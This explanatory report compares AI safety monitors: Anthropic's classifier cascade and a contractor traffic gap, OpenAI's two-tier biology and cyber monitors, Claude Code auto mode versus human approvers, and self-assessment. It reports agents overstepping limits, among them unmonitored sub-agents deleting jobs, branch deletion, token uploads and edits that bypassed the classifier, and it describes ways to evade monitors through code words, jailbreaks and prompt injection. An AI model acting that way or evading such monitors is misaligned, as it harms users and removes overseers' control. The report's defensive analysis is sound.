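After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate attack tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report on ai.rud.is, adds that the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62. Anthropic also argues that building a biological weapon would take sustained help over weeks. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less sure, because a single answer could be enough for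 someone stuck on one step.

The search makes widespread misuse unlikely, but it has limits. According to Constantin, Sonnet 5 went through the human side of the conversations. If it did not also read the replies, it shared a weakness of the 2025 design and could have missed requests that look harmless on their own. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low", and it has since raised that rating to "low".

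No change to the classifiers could have caught these exchanges, because a better probe, a lower threshold or a larger second stage only helps with traffic that enters the cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that configuration errors can make even perfect classifiers ineffective, and reports that bugs in the surrounding software had worked as attacks during testing. Anthropic published that warning in January 2026, when the contractor gap had been open for about eight months, and the gap stayed open for three more.

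Counting flags might have revealed the fault much sooner. The contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day. If 0.05% of them had triggered the classifiers, as in ordinary traffic, a working system would have raised about 200 flags a day, so a single day with none would have been a clear sign of a fault. This check requires someone to compare the number of flags with the number of exchanges on each route into the model, and to take the exchange count from a source that the classifier's settings cannot affect. Sending a known test attack through each route every day would serve the same purpose.

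Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI agents has gaps of the same kind. According to ai.rud.is, the company's monitors read 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. In one case, an employee's agent started other, unmonitored agents. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing.

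When the classifiers do read the traffic, a second stage filters their alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to review. thezvi notes that this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of Anthropic's tests it also threw out most of the true ones. A cascade can therefore lose a harmful case in three ways: the first stage never reads it, the first stage reads it but doesn't flag it, or a later stage discards it after a correct flag. A random audit can find all three only if the developer samples from the complete record of model use. If Anthropic had sampled only the traffic its classifiers had processed, the audit would have missed all 133 million exchanges.

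## OpenAI's biology monitors: escalating by subject

The first stage of OpenAI's biology cascade only identifies the subject of an exchange and leaves a reasoning model to judge the danger, whereas Anthropic's first stage scores how dangerous the exchange looks. OpenAI described its design in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, applied it to GPT-5 a month later, and has since built a version for cybersecurity.

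### A broad question first, a fine one second

The reasoning model sorts replies into categories, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists three main ones. "Biological weaponization" is help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading DNA order screening. "High-risk dual use" is help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is to make a vaccine. "Low-risk dual use" is general explanation that would not enable anyone to do laboratory work.

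Suppose a student asks how vaccines produce immunity, and a virologist asks for a detailed procedure for modifying a virus. The first monitor, a topical classifier, can safely give both the same score because both go to the reasoning model, which should allow the answer to the student and block the answer to the virologist. In the file-tidying example, the developer could also have caught most of the harm by sending the whole group to the judge, but that group was all of the traffic, whereas biology is presumably a small part of what people ask a general chatbot about.

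OpenAI set the classifier's threshold so that it would find at least 95% of biology content in a sample resembling real traffic. At that threshold, its recall was 96.0% and its precision 73.7%. For every 100 pieces of biology content, it therefore escalates 96, plus about 34 pieces on other subjects. If biology made up 2% of traffic (an invented figure), the reasoning model would read about 2.6% of all traffic. Each of the 34 false alarms requires a call to the reasoning model but need not affect the user. In a product for biologists, however, nearly everything would go to the reasoning model, so the classifier would save almost nothing.

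### What the classifier can still miss

An attacker can hide the subject of a harmful biology request by replacing an organism's name with a code word, or by asking only about a step that many harmless projects share, such as laboratory ventilation. If the classifier doesn't recognise the subject, the request never reaches the reasoning model, even if that model could have identified it as harmful.

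OpenAI reduces this risk by scanning user messages, calls to external tools and the final output. A request in code words may still produce a reply that is plainly about biology, which gives the classifier another chance to flag the exchange. Scanning the output helps much less if an attacker gets the model to reply in the same code.

The 96% may not reflect such attacks. Disguised requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so they hardly affect a figure measured on it. The labels were also synthetic, meaning software produced them. If that software labelled a disguised request as unrelated to biology, the classifier would have been marked correct for not escalating it.

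A user might also collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions. OpenAI considers this risk low because of a test in which people without a biology background answered questions about producing two biological agents. On one quiz, those with ChatGPT agent scored 50.5% and those without it scored 44.7%. On the other, the scores were 36.9% and 37.8%. But each quiz lasted an hour and OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it is weak evidence about a project that lasts for weeks.

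### What the two tiers catch together

OpenAI tested the two monitors on different material:

| Monitor | What it distinguishes | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% | content resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels |
| Reasoning model | disallowed biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | difficult cases that biology experts labelled |

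In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI reprints these figures without new tests, because the same monitors guard both products.

A harmful reply has to pass both tiers to count as caught, so a rough estimate of the recall of the whole cascade is

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

Of 100 harmful replies, the classifier would miss 4 and the reasoning model almost 16. A perfect classifier would raise the share caught by the two stages together to only 83.8%, while a perfect reasoning model would raise it to 96%. Escalating by subject has moved most of the errors to the reasoning model, which is better equipped to handle them.

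The multiplication assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, so that the reasoning model does as well on the cases it receives as it would on those the classifier missed. This assumption has a limited effect on the result. If both figures applied to the same set of harmful replies, the combined recall would have to be between 79.8% and 83.8%. It would be lowest if no reply were missed by both monitors, and highest if the reasoning model would also have missed every reply that the classifier missed.

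The bigger problem is that the figures cover different sets of replies. The classifier's recall is measured on biology of every kind, including homework. Its recall may be higher on openly dangerous biology and lower on disguised biology. The reasoning model's test included borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version of the model, so the model probably does better on plain requests for weapons. The 80% is best read as a rough figure for difficult cases, not as an estimate of how much harm gets through in ordinary use.

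The guarded model also refuses many requests itself. ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts that testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety had written to defeat it. If the monitors missed 19.6% of the remaining 12.1%, about 2.4% of such prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. This calculation relies much more than the first one on errors being independent, because a disguise that makes a request look harmless to the guarded model may well make it look harmless to the monitors too. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers so that their errors would coincide less often.

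Attack tests on GPT-5 give some direct evidence of how well the monitor works. Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted them into six types and examined ten examples of each. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and the other two were grading errors. That is much better than 80%, although six types are a narrow sample of what attackers might try. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to the monitors' design and written reasoning, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer.

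### From single messages to accounts

OpenAI expects that someone building a biological weapon would need help repeatedly over weeks or months, which gives the monitors many chances to catch them. If each harmful exchange had a 20% chance of passing unnoticed, five in a row would all pass unnoticed only 0.03% of the time. Automated systems and human reviewers therefore look for accounts that keep asking for such help. OpenAI can ban the user, try to stop them from returning under another account and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

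This calculation fails for a reliable jailbreak, which works every time once the attacker has found it. One jailbreak evaded every layer, but OpenAI argues that its developer would have set off numerous flags while working on it and lost the account. That seems plausible for the person who finds a jailbreak, but someone who gets a finished one from somebody else would not have set off those flags.

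To test the process, OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through it. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. Persistent attackers are easy to catch, though, and the test did not measure how many ordinary biologists would also be queued.

When another company builds its product on OpenAI's model, thousands of customers may share one account, so the account doesn't show which person sent a request. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets such companies mark which customer sent each request. OpenAI may hold back a flagged customer's output until the monitors have checked it. For other customers, the monitors may run while the model writes and interrupt it if necessary, which spares most users the delay but risks showing them part of a harmful answer. OpenAI had already acknowledged with ChatGPT agent that users might briefly see disallowed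 information in the agent's visible steps before the system blocked the final answer.

### The same design for cybersecurity

By March 2026, OpenAI had extended its two-tier monitoring to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that detects whether content concerns cybersecurity and a reasoning model that determines which threat category, if any, a reply falls into. The top category is help with unauthorised or destructive action against other people's systems, followed by higher-risk and then lower-risk dual-use work. The biology safeguards were the same as for GPT-5.

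Filtering by subject is probably less convenient for cybersecurity. Programmers deal with passwords, permissions and network connections all day, so it is hard to say where cybersecurity starts, and the reasoning model may have to read much of a coding product's traffic. The 96% recall applies only to biology.

OpenAI's response to a flag depends on whether it keeps the customer's conversations. Some businesses have an agreement that it will not, so their conversations cannot be reviewed later. Unless these customers have joined an access programme, a classifier blocks high-risk messages during the conversation. Where OpenAI keeps records, it relies more on investigating accounts afterwards and sends certain cases to a human reviewer.

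OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a monitor design shared across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it refers to escalating "higher-risk" content for deeper review, which suggests that subject alone no longer determines what gets that review. OpenAI has also added activation classifiers, which it first used with GPT-5.6. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it.

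The activation classifiers score danger directly, like Anthropic's probe, so they can lack a concept in a way that a topical classifier cannot. But they may catch requests that a topical classifier misses. To answer a question written in code words, the guarded model has to work out what the question is about, so its activations may reflect the real subject even if the words do not. OpenAI in effect has two cheap monitors that are likely to fail on different cases.

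The interruptions to legitimate work that OpenAI warns of in *Path to Astra* can also affect long-running agent tasks and work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

### Giving the monitor a fact from outside the text

The virologist in the earlier example may be developing a vaccine. The reasoning model can identify a detailed procedure as high-risk but cannot verify who is asking, so OpenAI's policy is to block the answer for everyone. In the notation of the worked example, the virologist and an attacker who sends the same request have the same φ(x).

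An access programme gives the monitor a way to distinguish vetted customers from other users. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI announced such a programme for customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use of the model. Customers who pass get detailed answers to dual-use questions, while the system continues to block help with weapons. The monitor then needs only the account a request came from, because people with better evidence have already made the difficult judgement about the customer.

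OpenAI has published figures for a similar arrangement in cybersecurity. Daybreak Blue gives selected organisations broader use of its models for defensive work. On tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. These exploits demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw, and defenders write them to decide which flaws to fix first. For authorised simulated attacks, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, so membership does not remove all safeguards.

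These figures suggest that the standard safeguards block nearly all legitimate work of some kinds, and that most of it becomes possible once OpenAI knows who is asking. They do not measure how well the programme keeps out people who should not have access. Vetting establishes that an organisation is genuine, but not who sends each request. OpenAI's analysis of threats to Astra includes stolen accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved purpose.

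Programmes of this kind also leave people out. Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, offers life science professionals several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September it was invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A student or an independent researcher without an institution's safety procedures may have a good reason to ask but be unable to prove it.

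### Sending flagged requests to an older model

Anthropic has used a less capable model in such cases. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the biology classifier to flag almost every biology question and sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that could give a malicious user less help. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Constellation Research, Opus answers in the same conversation, the user sees a notice about the switch, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus stays selected until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect later questions on other subjects.

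Rerouting a harmless request to an older model harms the user less than refusing it, so the developer can justify flagging many more requests. In the worked example, the blocking threshold is B/(B + M), where B is the loss from refusing a harmless user and M is the loss from a missed harm. If B is 10 and M is 1,000, the threshold is about 1%. If an answer from the older model reduces the user's loss to 2, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. This calculation assumes that a harmful request does no damage once it reaches the older model. That assumption is less likely to hold as the fallback model improves, and by August Anthropic was using the newer Opus 5 as the fallback.

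People who needed the stronger model lost more. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions in areas including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Switching models in the middle of a project can also make scientists' results hard to reproduce, so IntuitionLabs advises them to record the exact model and every fallback.

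HLTH (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 under US export controls after Amazon researchers described ways to bypass its protections. Anthropic worked with Amazon and the US authorities to strengthen the protections before restoring access.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had expected the broad classifier to frustrate legitimate users, but argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier described in the previous section reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now usually stay with Fable 5, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. The announcement includes no comparable figure for harmful requests.

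Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Better training data had helped the classifier tell a patient's question from a virologist's, but the classifier could not tell a virologist from someone posing as one. Anthropic, like OpenAI, points to vetted access as the way to handle that problem.

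The two companies used a broad subject boundary for different purposes. At OpenAI, content flagged as biology gets a second check, which a harmless question about vaccines should pass. At Fable 5's launch, nearly the same finding was enough to move the user to another model. OpenAI had tried something similar in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, switching users whose activity looked suspicious to a less capable model. It dropped the practice with GPT-5.4 and instead blocked individual messages and acted against accounts.

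## Approving an agent's commands: Claude Code's classifier compared with human reviewers

A monitor for a coding agent has to judge actions as well as answers. Until 2026, users usually judged the actions themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets Claude edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, asked for approval before most of these steps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of the requests. The company warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests.

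In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to approve commands. It mainly targets mistakes and "overeager" behaviour, where Claude tries to help but does more than the user would have allowed. In past incidents at the company, Claude deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A monitor that looks for malicious requests would have missed these incidents, because the users had not asked for anything harmful.

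### Rules, a one-word answer and a second look

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". Claude reads some files and edits one inside the project. Fixed rules allow the reading because it changes nothing, and the edit because the user can review and undo it later. Claude then writes a command that would delete a batch of branches from the shared server. Like other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, this command goes to the classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows it.

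The classifier is a Claude model (Sonnet 4.6 at launch) with written instructions. It first answers only yes or no to whether to block the command, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs. If the answer is yes, the same model gets the same text again with a different final instruction, and reasons before deciding. It should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

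When the classifier blocks a command, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, so a needless block usually means one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and brings in the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the session instead.

The first check works like a suspicion threshold, but it produces no score, so Anthropic has to reword the instruction to make the check more or less cautious. The second check can reason for longer but has the same information. It adds little computation because the system can reuse most of the work from the first check.

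### What the classifier does not see

The classifier sees only the user's messages and Claude's commands. Anthropic removes everything Claude writes to the user, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", because an agent that has rationalized a bad decision could otherwise persuade the classifier to accept it. Anthropic also removes the output of Claude's tools, including the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions there. A separate probe scans that output before Claude reads it and adds a warning if it looks like an attack.

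Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also read Claude's messages and the tool output, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Because of this omission, if Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked it up or made it up. The classifier may also be unable to tell whose job it is, and the second look doesn't add that information.

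### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. The harmless actions came from its employees' ordinary use. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. The data leaks were synthetic, and many were disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
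|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first check would block 850 of the 10,000 harmless actions, and the second look reduces this to 40. It therefore clears 810 of 850 false alarms, or about 95%. But it also clears some dangerous actions that the first check had caught. On the real overeager actions, the share caught falls from 93.4% to 83%, so the second look releases

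(93.4 − 83) / 93.4 ≈ 11%

of the dangerous actions it receives. On the synthetic leaks, the same calculation gives about 4%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Among a million actions, the second look would then prevent about 81,000 needless blocks and let through about 10 more dangerous actions, or roughly 7,800 needless blocks avoided for each additional dangerous action. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, the ratio would be about 780 to one.

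Each blocked action causes a retry and also counts towards the limit of 20 blocks. With the first check alone, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 with both stages. Without the second stage, Claude Code would keep interrupting people during long tasks, which auto mode is meant to avoid. The second stage is therefore useful even though stopping the deletion of a database might justify 7,800 retries.

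The figures for real overeager actions are very uncertain because there were only 52. The 17% miss rate represents nine actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The estimate that the second stage releases 11% of the dangerous actions it receives is based on five or six cases. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect. The direction of the change in the miss rate is more certain, because the second stage can only overrule blocks and so cannot reduce misses.

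### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and Claude force-pushes, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The user asked for a clean-up but never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of this one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

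This kind of missing concept is harder to supply than most. The classifier has the user's words and seems to understand what the command would do, but it also has to work out what the user would accept, which the words may not make clear. A stronger judge might read them more carefully, but the user could say directly whether the command is acceptable.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this distinction in April, independently of Anthropic. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target often was not, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Similar jobs, some belonging to other people, ran alongside the right one. They then compared each of the 253 changes Claude attempted with a list of what the user had authorised.

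| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier read | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Anthropic gives "cancel my job" as an example of a request where auto mode should block Claude from picking the closest match by name. In this test, the classifier allowed 17 of 32 unauthorised attempts to cancel jobs. It did somewhat better when a request covered many targets than when it named only one. This suggests it may respond to how much a command affects rather than to who owns the target, although the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

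Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their 81% does not estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, and they warn against comparing it with Anthropic's 17%. They also tested only one version of the product, in a simulated environment. But the test shows that the consent problem can get much worse when requests are vague, and that the classifier then also blocks many legitimate actions.

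The 51 unread edits have a different cause. When Claude could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them instead. The rules let that edit through as routine coding, so it never reached the classifier, like the contractor traffic at Anthropic. In the simulation, changing the list counted as deleting the files. That would not be true of every real system, but many companies do control servers and data through files of this kind.

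For risky actions that the user may well have authorised, Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation instead of refusing. Auto mode does this only indirectly, when Claude decides to ask or when the number of blocked actions reaches the limit. If the classifier wrongly concludes that the user consented, the command runs without the user's confirmation.

### Giving the classifier more facts

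Anthropic later gave the classifier facts about the system it protects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the classifier in response.

Most of the changes gave the classifier more context. When Claude is about to send code to a repository (an online store for a project's code), the classifier's input now includes whether the repository is public, private or trusted, because a command that is routine for a team's private repository can cause a serious leak if the repository is public. Before a command that could discard work, the input also includes whether the project has unsaved changes. Anthropic also lets companies add context by listing the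 repositories, storage and domains they trust.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 of 100 attacks, the new one would miss about 8 (6 of those 12 and about 2 of the other 88). Across all the attacks, including those Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes did more than fix known examples. But Anthropic also added rules for handling sensitive data, so the extra facts may not account for all of the improvement.

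The fact that a repository is public does not show whether the user wants to publish data there. Anthropic now avoids this question for data leaks with a rule that the classifier should never approve them, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule should prevent mistakes about consent for this one kind of harm, though it somewhat inconveniences users who did consent.

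The code that a command calls can hide whether the command is dangerous. For example, a programmer might run "make clean" to delete temporary files before rebuilding a program, but a file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could include the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind. They paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command, so a monitor that reads only those two things can't tell the tasks apart, as in the worked example.

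The Caper system first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project. It then gives a language model a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to connect to the internet. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
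| Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper's approver without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The first two rows use Claude Code and the other three use the researchers' own software. Without the report, Caper's approver prevented most of the harm but also blocked most of the harmless twins. Asking the model to predict what a command would do prevented more harm but did not reduce the false alarms. Only showing the approver the observed effects greatly reduced both kinds of error, because those effects differed between the twins.

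Sandboxing added only about half a second to each command the approver allowed, and the total cost rose from $0.017 to $0.019 per task on another benchmark. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier model, and they designed the tasks to expose this weakness, so the 62.7% doesn't describe auto mode in ordinary use. Sandboxing can also miss harm, because a program could behave well in the sealed copy and do damage later, and no system can undo a message it has already sent to the outside world. The approver still has to decide whether the user wanted the effects it sees.

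### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A classifier with these faults may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic tested this before making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a purpose-built environment and approved Claude Code's requests as they went. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about dangerous commands. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

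The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other allowed, and the remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If auto mode and a human reviewer had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than auto mode alone. Adding the reviewer would also have brought back all the approval requests. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Six is a small number, but there is no sign that people were good at catching what the classifier missed.

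Testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's results did not change. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not the low refusal rate at the start. Testers may have already trusted Claude, or wanted to finish the task.

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people now approve 97% of requests to run single commands or make changes. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was known.

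Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. This shows that the same users read and disagree when a question is infrequent and affects the outcome they care about. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because many probably just want a different approach.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Anthropic designed the study, chose the dangerous commands and benefits commercially if people let Claude work longer without interruption. The gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, but it could depend on which commands were tested. These were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's worst known errors concern actions that a user might have wanted. The published results also don't include false alarms from the experiment, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably didn't succeed by refusing indiscriminately,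 since its earlier false-positive rate was 0.4%, though Anthropic measured that rate on different data and has since changed the classifier.

The testers, who were paid to work on an invented project, also had less reason to read commands carefully than a developer who might delete a week of their own work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. In a game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, people missed only a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. The commands were different, but the result suggests that people can recognise many dangerous commands when their task is to look for them.

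The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation and worries more about prompt injection. For example, the instructions for a software package might tell Claude to download files with a second package, which then steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather limit what an agent can reach. As in the "make clean" example, the harm is in code that the command does not show.

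Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with auto mode off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models rejected nearly all of these attacks on their own, the test provides very little evidence about how much the classifier adds.

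### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in actual use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who allow such analysis. It used a model to rate how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live service's production database. By these ratings, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

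This avoids the problem of testers with nothing at stake, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to approve actions themselves when working on important production systems. If they follow this advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake does serious damage, regardless of which reviewer is better.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode ones. Then about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, and the apparent advantage would disappear. These flag counts are invented, but without the real ones the comparison only mildly supports the experiment.

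Customer accounts are even weaker evidence. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reads 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to check how many of the blocks were correct to know whether they were useful.

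### Routine approvals and selected cases

The experiment tested people on a stream of requests that were almost all harmless. It did not test them on a few cases already picked out by a monitor, which are what human reviewers would normally see in a cascade and what specialist staff see when they review flagged accounts. The results are therefore strong evidence against asking a user to approve every command, but weak evidence about human review in general.

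Reviewing only the actions that the classifier flags would change a person's task considerably. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the full classifier, at its March error rates, would flag about 48 harmless actions for each dangerous one. The reviewer would then see a dangerous action about once in 49 cases instead of once in 10,000. They would reach 50 requests, where the testers' results were worst, only after about 12,500 actions. They could also see the classifier's reason for each flag, which the testers did not have. The reviewer might still make bad decisions, since the testers did badly even at the start of a session.

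Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a system in which a small model approved about 90% of actions as routine and sensitive ones went to a person through Slack. The engineer stopped using it when auto mode became available, but still reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both arrangements escalate actions based on their subject, as OpenAI's biology cascade does.

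An engineer at Gusto switches to manual approval of each command when working on production systems. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, even though most interactive sessions now start in auto mode. Manual approval may work better in these cases than it did in an experiment where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because someone who turns it on for a single risky task has a reason to read each command and turns it off before the requests become routine.

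## Claude's self-assessment: the guarded model as its own monitor

Anthropic keeps Claude's messages away from auto mode's classifier because they might persuade it to approve a bad command. Another of its monitors does nearly the opposite by having the model that held a conversation judge it, with everything the model read and wrote still in view. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. Anthropic has used it since June 2026 to look for users who misuse Claude. They say monitoring has to keep pace with what the models can do. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, Claude Code did most of the work of trying to break into about thirty organisations.

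### What Claude records after each reply

After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude answers with a compact record of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. According to AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, users see neither the instruction nor the record, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

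A second Chinese report, 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), describes an example that Anthropic published. A user mentions a company security exercise and asks for a script that encrypts a folder, and Claude writes it. The user then asks for a version that deletes the original files, leaves a ransom note and spreads to other computers, and Claude writes that too. In its assessment, Claude classifies the conversation as ransomware, records that it did not refuse, and gives the conversation the highest priority, 10. In another example, Claude refused, and the conversation still got a priority of 5. Recording refused requests is useful because a refused user may well try again.

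A model could write ransomware and then report it, because recognising harm and refusing to help are partly separate abilities. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which tested older models, found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it had correctly identified as harmful, and that Mistral Large answered more than half. It also found that simply asking general-purpose models whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialised monitors on the market. Self-assessment uses a model's ability to recognise harm in conversations it failed to refuse.

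### Why the assessment is cheap

As a language model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word it writes. A separate judge cannot use this cache, so it has to process the whole conversation again, usually along with a long written policy. Claude can start its assessment from the cached results. If a conversation had 10,000 tokens and the policy 2,000, a judge would have to process 12,000 tokens, while self-assessment might need 30 for the instruction and a few more for the answer.

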